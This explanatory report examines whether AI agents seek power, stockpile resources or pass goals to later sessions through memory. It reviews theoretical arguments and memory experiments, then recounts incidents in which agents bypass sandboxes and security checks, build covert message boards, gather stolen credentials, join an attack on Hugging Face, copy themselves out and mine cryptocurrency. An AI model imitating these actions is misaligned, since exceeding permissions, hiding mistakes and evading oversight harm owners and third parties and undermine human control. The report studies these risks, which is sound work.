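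Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. Their result requires only that changing some setting, such as the agent's goal, can redirect its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. One of their examples is a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6, then chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Most settings lead to B, although the rule doesn't optimize anything. A rule that always chooses A can't be redirected, so the result doesn't apply to it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes the same work, extends the argument to agents that learn by interacting with their environment.

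This limits what the extension predicts about standing agents. The result might apply if the firm's agent kept its key whenever the next job might need it, because its choices would then vary with the job. An agent trained to give up every key at the end of every job would be more like the rule that always chooses A.

### From useful to pursued

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that people have drawn much stronger conclusions from these theorems than they support. He separates three claims: that power would help an agent reach many different goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. He says that more money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could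 get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He also objects to predicting behaviour by counting states. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this were a sound prediction, developers could easily make agents safe by adding Dreamland. Someone might reply that a sensible agent would see the Dreamland states as much the same, but they would then have to give up the prediction that agents avoid shutdown, because it also relies on counting states. This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour from the theorem, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

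Thorstad adds that swapping an agent's rewards between states describes a different possible agent. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will choose shutdown, even if most rearrangements of those values would favor another state. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this point. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think that one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

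An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources more directly. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) explains that their agent moves resources between regions of a simple universe and saves what it doesn't spend. It will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever this helps it elsewhere, and it will take resources from a region it does care about if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Suppose the camping firm's agent shares a computing budget with the bookkeeping agent and values the bookkeeping at no more than $15. A gain of $20 on its own work would be enough for it to drain the budget. Thorstad replies that designers choose how much the agent cares about each region and could set that value high.

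Thorstad's criticism is strongest against predictions of catastrophe. An agent would have to disregard almost everything people care about to take over the world, but it needs only a small benefit and no strong objection to keep a spare key. Thorstad says that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. His distinction still applies to the key, because the agent may see that the key would be useful and return it anyway.

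*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original idea with fewer assumptions about how rewards add up over time. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, practically every agent with any preferences will choose it, even if it must give up a little or take a small risk to do so. The same reasoning applies to free information, which never leaves an agent with fewer choices because the agent can always ignore it.

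Tarsney concedes that these conditions rarely hold exactly. Most choices close off some possibilities as they open others. If an agent spends the $10 on computing credit, for example, it can't spend it on repairs. Without knowing the agent's goals, an observer often can't say which choice gives it more power. Gathering information can also have a drawback, because it takes up space in a limited context window. Tarsney thinks the predictions are more useful for agents that could gain near-absolute power, and few agents that look after a firm's website could do that.

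### What has to be true of the agent

A positive payoff affects an agent's choice only if the agent meets certain conditions. Carlsmith lists these conditions for power-seeking, and most of them apply even to a modest stockpile.

His first group of conditions concerns agency. The agent must be able to make and compare plans, and its behaviour must result from this planning. A language model can write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their consequences. The agent must also carry the plan out, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. And it must consider the plan at all. An employee may never think of embezzling money, and might reject the idea at once if it came up.

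The second group concerns motivation. Besides a long enough planning horizon, the agent needs to care at least a little about causing some outcome.

The third group concerns incentives. Carlsmith compares an agent's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, and names four factors that decide between them:

- satisfaction, or how good the alternative is for the agent
- ambition, or how much it values what it would gain
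- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing

He illustrates them with an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and then live under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is in her job.

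The same comparison applies to the reserve example, where the agent may be able to ask for a reserve instead of hiding one. Over 100 sessions, the reserve is worth about $7.35 after its cost. If asking takes $1 of the agent's time and the owner agrees four times out of five, asking is worth about $4.90 on average. When hiding the reserve is the only way to get one, the expected penalty has to exceed about $7.35 to deter the agent. When the agent can also ask, an expected penalty above about $2.50 makes asking the better choice. An agent that objects to deception might ask even if there were no penalty for hiding the reserve.

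Carlsmith thinks people arguing about AI takeover often skip this comparison because they imagine a system that could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route that avoids whatever it objects to, so even a slight benefit from power could be enough for it to try. But the camping firm's owner can check the accounts and revoke the agent's access, so the chance and consequences of failure matter a great deal for that agent.

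The payoff formulas assume two of Carlsmith's conditions, that the agent compares plans and that it values the results of later sessions (w is above zero). An agent that writes tests out of habit may act in line with the formulas without comparing plans. If w is zero, no note, script or reserve is worth making, however long the deployment lasts. A positive w could come from the owner's instructions or from a goal learned in training. The formulas also need reasonable estimates. In the first example, estimating the guide's chance of survival at 90% when it is actually 95% would reverse the decision.

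Carlsmith thinks existing agents plan, act on their plans and pursue outcomes, at least in weak forms. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider plans to seize power and whether they look far enough ahead. He sees no strong commercial reason to build agents that care about the unlimited future, and he thinks many tasks are too short for large-scale power-seeking to be useful. But some useful jobs, such as managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow over five years, seem to need a long horizon. A small reserve needs a much shorter one. The reserve in the example becomes worthwhile after five weeks of nightly sessions, so an agent told to keep the website running all season would already have reason to consider it.

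## Can memory change an agent's goals?

The payoff calculations treated an agent's goals as fixed, but memory may change those too. After a year of taking notes, the camping firm's agent might pursue different goals than it did on its first night. With the model's weights fixed, any such change has to come from stored text.

### How a stored conclusion can change an agent's values

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that an agent that stores its conclusions can change its working values without retraining, because it applies its values through its beliefs about the world. For example, a child who learns that meat comes from killed animals may become a vegetarian. Most new beliefs, such as which folder the reports go in, only make an agent better at its job. But if a model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concluded that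 some animals or AI systems count as people, and saved that conclusion, it would apply the same trained values to a much larger group in later sessions.

Developers have good reason to let agents keep their conclusions, because working out an answer again costs money and may fail. Herd thinks it would be hard to separate the useful conclusions from the ones that shift the agents' values.

Herd also describes "value crystallization", in which an agent reflects on a vague mixture of values and gradually makes them consistent. The result might depend on the order of the agent's experiences or mainly on its starting point, and it could be better or worse than the original mixture. His evidence from existing systems was thin, mostly anecdotes he hadn't examined closely, such as chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive. But he pointed out that researchers could immediately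 test the idea with simple agents in text-based worlds. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulation suited to this. Each agent has a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a copy that it may rewrite after reflecting on important memories. Researchers can compare the two profiles at regular intervals.

### Four changes that can look alike

If the camping firm's agent stops doing what the owner asked, its memory could be responsible in four different ways.

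| Change | What happens | At the camping firm |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting the goal | The agent loses or overlooks the instruction | A summary omits the database move, so the agent doesn't prepare for it |
| Reinterpreting the goal | The agent keeps the instruction but applies it differently | "No changes on Saturdays" becomes "the owner dislikes changes", and the agent stops installing updates |
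| Adopting a new goal from notes | One session writes down an aim that nobody assigned, and later sessions pursue it | A session writes that the firm must never replace the agent, and later sessions hide its mistakes |
| Receiving false memories | An outsider plants an entry | A fraudster adds a note that the owner has approved a payment |

Forgetting is one cause of goal drift in long runs. Reinterpretation can come from reasoning, as in Herd's example, or from repeated summarizing. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the latter semantic drift and illustrates it with a user preference whose strength changes as the agent repeatedly summarizes it.

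False memories are a security problem, and they can mislead an agent whose values are fine. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a memory entry can return to the context window weeks after someone wrote it and influence what the agent does. *Bad Memory* (2026) mentions a real campaign in which malicious add-ons altered agents' memory files.

An agent can adopt a new goal from its notes without any outsider being involved, and the owner's instruction may still be in the file, word for word. This is the case that worries Mallen.

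### How a rare value could spread

Mallen makes his argument in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025). Misaligned values conflict with what the developers intended, and "memetic" refers to ideas that spread by copying.

The process starts with a disposition that a model rarely shows. In Mallen's example, an AI sometimes notices that it dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Usually it responds in a small, short-sighted way, such as replacing filler text with something more pleasant. Occasionally, it writes a note encouraging future instances of the same model to improve AI welfare. It does this secretly because it expects the developer to object to the cost.

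Later instances read the note, so a concern that used to arise by chance is now present from the start of their work. They may act on it more often and add notes of their own. Mallen thinks the concern could eventually become strong and long-term enough to motivate them to try to take power over the company, perhaps by tampering with the training data for future models.

He expects long-term, influence-seeking values to spread more readily than others. A model that aims to affect what happens next year has a reason to recruit next year's sessions to that goal, while one that aims only to finish tonight's repair gains nothing by passing its goal on. Writing a note is an easy way to recruit later sessions, and it is itself a preparatory action.

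A commenter on the Alignment Forum version, *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread*, doubts that this selection would be strong enough to produce power-seeking values. Training makes a huge number of adjustments to a model's weights, while notes go through fewer and gentler rounds of selection. If training hasn't produced such values, the commenter argues, a weaker process probably won't either. Notes that prove useful only after six months also get few chances to spread, so notes that help sooner should outcompete them. On this view, the habits most likely to spread soon are careless work and cheating, which training already produces.

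Mallen replies that he expects dangerous goals to come from an unusually ambitious task or from reflection, and that his argument doesn't require them to be the easiest goals to find. He also considers the difference between training and deployment important, because developers delete an agent's work at the end of a training episode, while a deployed agent's project continues and future instances can help or harm it. An agent that cares about the project therefore has a reason to protect its current aims from change. The reader grants that long-term thinking comes more naturally in deployment, but still thinks that text that could turn a current model into a schemer would be very hard to find.

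### Why a test before deployment could miss it

Suppose a model writes such a note in one session out of 1,000. A test of 100 sessions would miss this about 90% of the time. One agent that runs nightly for fourteen months would have about a 35% chance of writing at least one such note, and a company with 10,000 nightly agents could expect ten a night. Once the note is in an agent's memory, every later session may read it, so it can keep influencing the agent even if the model never writes another.

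A bigger test would catch more of the notes but might still miss their effects. Mallen points out that the final behaviour may depend on a long chain of changes to the memory, each building on the last. Testers could invent a memory as large as the one the agent will have after a year, but couldn't easily reproduce the process that determines which notes are kept. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with slow drift, which may produce no detectable anomaly at any single step. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* adds that a model might pass on a harmful state without being affected by it, in which case testing that model's own actions would not reveal the harmful state.

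### What a record of its own past makes possible

Memory can also make an agent more capable without changing its goals. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks* (DeChant, 2025) discusses episodic memory, the psychological term for records of events one took part in. In people, it seems closely tied to foresight. Patients with damage to the brain regions that support it often struggle to imagine future events in detail, and some psychologists think people plan by recombining pieces of past experiences. If agents can do something similar, the camping firm's log of old database moves would help the agent foresee problems with the next one.

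The same log could help an agent deceive its owner. To keep up a deception for weeks, an agent has to track what it has done and what it has reported. It could also learn when audits usually happen and behave well at those times. However, DeChant's experimental evidence linking memory to deception was weak. Under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation, GPT-4 deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning, but a scratchpad is at best a crude form of memory.

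Other risks can arise without bad intentions. An agent may remember private information that its user wants it to forget, or draw the wrong lesson from an episode. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. The next time it bakes, it enters the neighbour's flat without asking, because it never understood that the owner had permission. He also compares recalled episodes to the examples in a prompt. Researchers had already found that several hundred examples could override a model's safety training, so a large enough collection of memories might do the same by accident.

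However, an owner who can't watch every job can ask an agent with a good memory what it did, and an accurate history is the starting point for explaining why it did it. The owner can also shape the agent's later plans by choosing which episodes it keeps. DeChant notes that an agent's history is unusually easy to withhold from the agent because, unlike most other information, it isn't on the internet.

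### Ordinary memories and unsafe behaviour

Several experiments since then support DeChant's worry about accidental effects. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a set of software repairs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the comparison was with an empty memory, some of the drop in refusals may come from having any long coding text in the context window. When the researchers told the agent to treat its notes only as references, refusals rose to 66.9%.

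The same team wrote 40 short histories in which an agent had earned good feedback for certain actions, then gave them to seven models with a new request where those actions would be harmful. In one case, a medical agent that had learned to offer reassurance suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The models responded unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. The histories were artificial, and the models are now old. In a related simulation, the memories built up through interaction. A customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it was treating refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety score had fallen sharply. The score came from only ten test questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

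In deployment, it is hard to tell whether an agent has changed or its tasks have. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant on messages from the American energy company Enron in the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated with or without memory, partly because the emails became more sensitive. The team therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy on the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if an agent without memory had answered the same request safely and the unsafe content came from a stored record.

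In a simulated medical practice and a university office, these violations generally increased as the memory grew. They reached roughly 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old records, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for one that relied on recent records. Changing the order of the interactions didn't remove the trend. The tests used requests that had caused problems in a pilot, so the percentages don't measure how often violations would happen in normal use.

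Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on two platforms that give an agent access to a user's files and credentials. Each agent had a note describing a routine that could expose a password, surrounded by up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, violations increased with the amount of unrelated text, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on the other.

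In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stored preferences, such as thrift or impatience, and then set them tasks where those preferences didn't apply. Across 105 scenarios and eight models, the agents chose worse tool settings 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. This comparison helps to separate the effect of what a memory contains from the effect of simply having one. The camping firm's agent might similarly note that the owner likes cheap office supplies and start keeping fewer backups.

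All of these agents behaved differently because of their memories, but none needed a new goal. They copied a past success, mixed up two contexts or applied a preference too widely. The refund case comes closest to a change of goal, since the agent came to treat good ratings as good service. It fits Herd's argument better than Mallen's.

### Passing a goal to the next session

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested Mallen's central step more directly. They gave a model a misaligned goal in its standing instructions and put it in a session where it couldn't act on that goal. A later session used the same model with neutral instructions, an unrelated task and the permissions the earlier session had lacked. Only the memory carried over. In one scenario, the earlier agent regarded a team's wiki folder as a security threat but had no tool for deleting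 it, so it wrote a note. The later agent, asked to save some changes to the code, found the folder and deleted the team's only copy of its operating guides.

The experiment covered 20 such scenarios and 11 models. When the instructions stated the goal explicitly, the later agent carried it out in 58% of runs, with rates ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These instructions could also hint that the agent should pass the goal on. When the instructions described only the agent's values and character, the rate was 18%. Both averages leave out Claude Fable 5 because safety filters blocked most of its scenarios. With neutral instructions in both sessions, no model pursued the misaligned goal.

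The 18% figure is closer to Mallen's scenario, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen naturally, because an automated search selected instructions that produced the behaviour. One set of instructions described an agent that keeps working notes because similar environments recur. Das and colleagues claim only that such transfers can happen. The result for neutral instructions suggests that these models don't usually start the process themselves, although a few runs per scenario could easily miss a one-in-1,000 event. There are some signs outside this experiment of models doing so. Das and colleagues cite OpenAI reports of models that wrote unauthorised instructions into their own compaction summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes.

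Some notes remained effective for a long time. The team tested ten pairings of model and scenario, inserting up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. The memory grew substantially in eight pairings, and in five of those the later agent still acted on the note at close to the maximum rate after 100 sessions. The effect faded in the three most harmful scenarios, and in one of them an agent in an intermediate session identified the note as malicious and saved a warning. Intermediate sessions could add notes but not delete them, so notes persisted more easily than they would in systems that regularly rewrite their memories.

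One model's notes could also affect a different model. In a scenario where the agent could copy itself to an outside computer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in five of eight runs after reading notes from the weaker GPT-5 Mini, but in only one of eight when it used notes from its own earlier session. So if the camping firm replaced its model overnight, a better-behaved new model might act on the old one's aims.

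It is less clear that the later agent adopts the goal. It attempted the harmful action in 72% of runs where it had the opportunity, but also in 32% of runs where the action was impossible or out of place. An agent that had adopted the goal would presumably wait for a better opportunity, so some of these agents may just have been following an instruction they trusted.

The experiment also gives little evidence that influence-seeking values spread especially well. Many of the goals that spread, such as softening the wording of a user's emails, had nothing to do with long-term influence. Under explicit instructions, the clearly harmful goals, which included gaining power and escaping shutdown, spread in 48% of runs, compared with 68% for the other goals. But the researchers supplied the goals, so the results can't show which ones a model would choose to pass on.

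### Reading, resetting and relying on the record

One reply to Mallen is that people can read plain-text notes but not a model's weights, and Mallen recommends keeping memories readable. But a harmful note can look like an ordinary policy, and Das and colleagues found that neither automated screening nor removing the memory tool fully stopped goals from spreading. Testing a note's effect may reveal more than reading it. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares paired runs to measure how a single memory changes an agent's next action and what follows from it.

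People can also reset an agent's memory. Mallen says that developers can almost always return an agent to its initial state, which makes goals acquired through memory easier to undo than goals learned in training. But the reset has to be complete. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let it build up memories and then restored the original description. One model's responses stayed nearly as far from its original ones as before, because the memories were still there. Clearing the memories too would give the model exactly the same input as at the start. For the camping firm, that would mean losing the useful notes along with the harmful ones, and the owner would first have to notice that something was wrong.

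A stable record may also keep an agent on its assigned goal. If every session begins with the owner's original instructions, the agent is less likely to forget them or rely on a distorted summary. *Springdrift* (2026) proposes a similar system with fixed commitments and an append-only memory, so that the operator can reconstruct past decisions. Memory can spread corrections as well as bad goals, as in the session that saved a warning about a malicious note.

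This protection works only if the agent follows the record. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) argues that models often fail to act on retrieved memories over long sessions, even when the text is in the context window. An owner therefore can't rely on a clearly stated goal to keep the agent pursuing it, though the same unreliability would also weaken the effect of a harmful note.

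## Have agents been seen preparing or stockpiling?

In most experiments on memory and goals, researchers supplied a goal or a memory and watched how it affected later behaviour. Those experiments provide less evidence about whether agents prepare or stockpile when nobody sets them up to do so. The main evidence on that comes from developers' incident reports, which describe agents that left notes for other agents, collected access keys and, in one case, mined cryptocurrency on the computers that were training them. None of these incidents shows that an agent acted this way because it expected a long deployment.

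### Four grades of evidence

The incidents can be sorted into four grades, from an agent that keeps trying to finish a task to agents that gather access they have identified as unauthorized.

| Grade | What an observer sees | At the camping firm | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The agent keeps pushing towards its goal within one run | It spends an hour trying to publish a repair that the server rejects | Diligence that looks no further than tonight |
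| Carry-over | The agent leaves something that helps a later run | It writes the invoice test | Habit, or an instruction |
| Accumulation | The agent gets or keeps more than its task needs | It keeps the administrator key after the database move | Forgetting, or curiosity about its surroundings |
| Forbidden accumulation | The agent does this against instructions | It keeps the key after the owner tells it to hand it back | A lost or unclear instruction |

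A higher grade means the behaviour should worry an owner more, not that it takes more foresight. An agent that forgets to hand back a key may get the most worrying grade without thinking ahead, while writing a good hand-over note can take foresight and give no cause for worry. To show that a long planning horizon caused the behaviour, an observer would need to see the behaviour change when the agent's expected future changes.

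### A model built for very long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI then gave staff limited access to the model and monitored what the model did.

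In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun (the contest METR also used) in which fewer training steps made a better result. It found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's own instructions, which ask people to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, blocked outside access. Earlier models had given up when this happened, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness and then published the result.

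The model persisted against an instruction, but this isn't accumulation, because it used the access it gained for the upload it thought the task required. Its two sets of instructions also conflicted, which may explain why it ignored one of them. The upload did help later runs. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7 also built on it when another company tested that model on the contest. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its own model intended the upload to help later runs.

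In a second case, OpenAI asked the model to solve a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. The model tried to recover those solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a security check stopped it, it found a way past the check and openly described this in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. The model sought access it shouldn't have had, but it did so to solve the assigned problem. Its openness also makes it unlikely that it was secretly stockpiling access for later.

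OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like these. While working on the problem, it found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. An agent that breaks a spending limit on its third day of work may therefore have forgotten it. But OpenAI gives no figures for how quickly instructions fade, and forgetting can't explain the second case, where the model knowingly bypassed a check.

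Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource it had seen earlier was missing. It then explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines, with no good reason to do so. This looks a little like stockpiling, but the model may only have been searching for the missing resource.

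OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. Its account mentions no case of the model saving money, computing power or keys for later. The account shows that a model built for long tasks can be much more persistent than its predecessors, which is different from planning further ahead.

### Notes left for other agents

On the day it published that account, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident traces the events back to May.

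On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. While looking for another way to get them, it accidentally left a file in Artifactory, an internal service from which agents fetched software. Four days later, a different agent needed a missing protein database. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note there asking for it. Other agents started to find such notes on 13 May and added their own requests, and the notes gradually became a message board. The agents wrote and read the notes using access OpenAI had given them.

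Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI executives, describes the agents as copies that the model had launched to tackle a task. The technical report instead describes agents in separate runs that came across one another's notes. The report's version is more interesting as evidence of carry-over, because copies working on one task have an obvious reason to share notes, while a note left for an agent in another run helps only if that agent reads it and chooses to respond.

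OpenAI later reviewed how its models had behaved in training and found a common pattern. An agent would write notes into a shared system, often as external memory or to test the system. Another agent would find them, infer that it wasn't alone and start to communicate. Many of these notes may therefore have begun as an agent's reminders to itself within a single run. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating grew out of training with an official tool for working together, where agents benefit from cooperating. In one training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

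Agents also rebuilt the board after OpenAI removed it. In late June, agents in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, gained administrator control of Artifactory. One of them created a user account there that would outlast its session. The agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI then replaced the service, cancelled the agents' credentials and wiped the board. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, two days later, agents found another way to leave messages.

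The new agents couldn't read the deleted notes, so the second board doesn't show that a group remembered its plans. OpenAI points out that the research model behind most of the activity had trained while the first board existed. The model may have learned from this that Artifactory was a good place to look for other agents, in which case its weights carried the idea from the first board to the second. The new agents also faced similar circumstances, including impossible tasks and a shared service, so they could have come up with the same idea independently. The account that one agent created in June is better evidence of preparation, because it was useful only if someone came back to it.

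### Did the message board work as a common memory?

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the second board by 13 July. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

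The message board worked as a memory because what agents wrote on it stayed there, and later runs found it and acted differently as a result. The agent that started the board learned that a new agent had the same task and a much larger budget, so it sent the new agent a file of its findings. The new agent read the file, called the sender its predecessor and decided to skip a check that the sender had already done. The camping firm's notes are meant to save work in the same way. Other agents seem to have copied their notes to the board so that the notes would survive when the agents' computing environments reset. After 13 July, another group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' method for proving who had written a message.

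The board, though, probably served more as a conversation than as a memory. Most of the agents ran at the same time, and even the founder was still working when it handed over its findings. Some agents could run for days, so an agent that cared only about its own run still had good reason to post a question and wait for an answer. Each agent was a separate run with its own budget. The board therefore gave a group of agents a common memory for several days, but it doesn't show how one agent would use its memory over months.

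The best evidence of carry-over comes from agents that prepared for benefits they would never see. Several arranged for information about how the evaluation scored them to reach the board after their runs had ended. One reasoned that it wouldn't see the result but its peers would. Others took part in experiments that could ruin their chances of completing their tasks. The organisers looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose. But one agent with a very large remaining budget, which had already concluded that it had almost no chance of a good score, agreed to end its run early after others pressed it.

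Not all of the agents agreed to such sacrifices. The agent that first proposed collecting information about the scoring set up its own attempt, then removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it thought the risk to its own task outweighed what the group would learn. In their written reasoning, these agents weighed a sacrifice now against a benefit later, much as the payoff calculations do. But the benefits were at most a few days away and went to other agents.

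Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings, and that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Either could explain the sacrifices, such as stopping early, even if the agents weren't considering what their successors would gain.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when their tasks were harder and when they could reason for longer. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A longer run gives an agent more chances to come across the board and more time to run out of legitimate ideas. This is a simpler explanation for the link with longer reasoning than that agents with more time ahead of them care more about the future.

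### Collecting access

The agents on the board gathered a lot of access. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials left in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Between 9 and 13 July, agents also stored more credentials, data and attack tools in an account belonging to another company's customer. By 13 July, they had regained administrator control of Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues don't know what the agents used it for, if anything.

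To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting into it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
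| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The figure of 66 is the most direct evidence of accumulation in the incident, because these agents wanted access for more than one immediate purpose. But it is uncertain, because Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. About 7% of the records also contained small passages that agents had falsified.

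Many agents wrote that their task covered only the target program and not Hugging Face's systems, so they knew the attack was out of bounds. Their collecting therefore counts as forbidden accumulation. Only a few agents held back. One refused to join, and another kept using its stolen access but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

Even so, it isn't clear that this was stockpiling. The agents may have collected the credentials while searching for something that worked, rather than to keep in reserve. Many had tasks they couldn't complete in the intended way, and they wrongly believed the scorer would read their records to check how they had found the answer, so they were looking for any way to fool it. An agent in that position can't tell which key will help, so it has no obvious point at which to stop collecting them.

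A smaller case has the same difficulty. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment in which agents carry out research on AI systems with a fixed budget. During one run, Claude Opus 5 found credentials that gave it access to models outside its budget. It sent requests to about 14 models and checked its balance before and after each one, which confirmed that the requests weren't charged to its budget. The experiment permitted it to use only Opus 5 itself for this kind of help. A monitoring agent reported the activity and the researchers stopped the run. By then, 15 requests had succeeded, worth about $0.06.

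The repeated balance checks suggest that the agent was testing whether it could get computing power for free. That is a first step towards accumulating computing power against the rules of the experiment. But the researchers intervened before the agent had submitted anything, so nobody knows whether it would have used the extra access for its task, saved it for later or not used it at all. The team reports this behaviour in one run, which is not enough to estimate how often it happens.

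### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest case of an agent getting a resource its task didn't need is in *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model called ROME. An Alibaba Cloud firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a configuration error. When the alerts continued, the team checked the training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

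The agent mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors assigned to its training and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. No prompt asked for either action, and neither was necessary for the tasks. Alerts recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

Mining turns computing power into money, so the case looks like a clear example of instrumental convergence, and the team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training. However, the team doesn't show that the agent had a use for the money. They don't report whether the mining earned anything, who controlled any proceeds or whether a later run could have spent them. They also don't report how many episodes involved mining, so the behaviour could have been very rare.

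Other explanations are at least as plausible. Internet text contains many descriptions of attackers who break into a server and start mining, and a model with access to a powerful server might have continued that familiar sequence. Reinforcement learning also makes agents try many actions, some of which will be harmful. The team didn't test these explanations. It also didn't vary how long the agent expected to keep running, so we can't tell from this case whether a longer deployment would have led to more mining.

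The agent clearly took more than it needed, and without permission. It may also have broken an explicit instruction, but that is less certain, because the boundaries the team describes were ones it had assumed, and it doesn't quote a rule that the agent had read. The difference would hardly affect the camping firm's bill, but it would affect how the owner could prevent a repeat, since a clearer rule can help only an agent that reads and follows rules.

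### Experiments with budgets and deadlines

Incidents can't distinguish between these explanations, because runs differ in many ways. A controlled experiment would vary only the expected length of the deployment and measure what the agent saved or kept. A limited search found no such study. It also found no test of whether standing agents prefer a small reward now or a larger one later, but it didn't cover that subject well enough to suggest that none exists.

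The closest experiment is *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), in which agents ran a simulated software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash left at the end. At the start of each simulated week, the agent loses its history and keeps only its instructions and a file of notes that it can edit, so each week is much like a session of an always-on agent. The researchers ran each of 16 models three times. The table shows some of the results.

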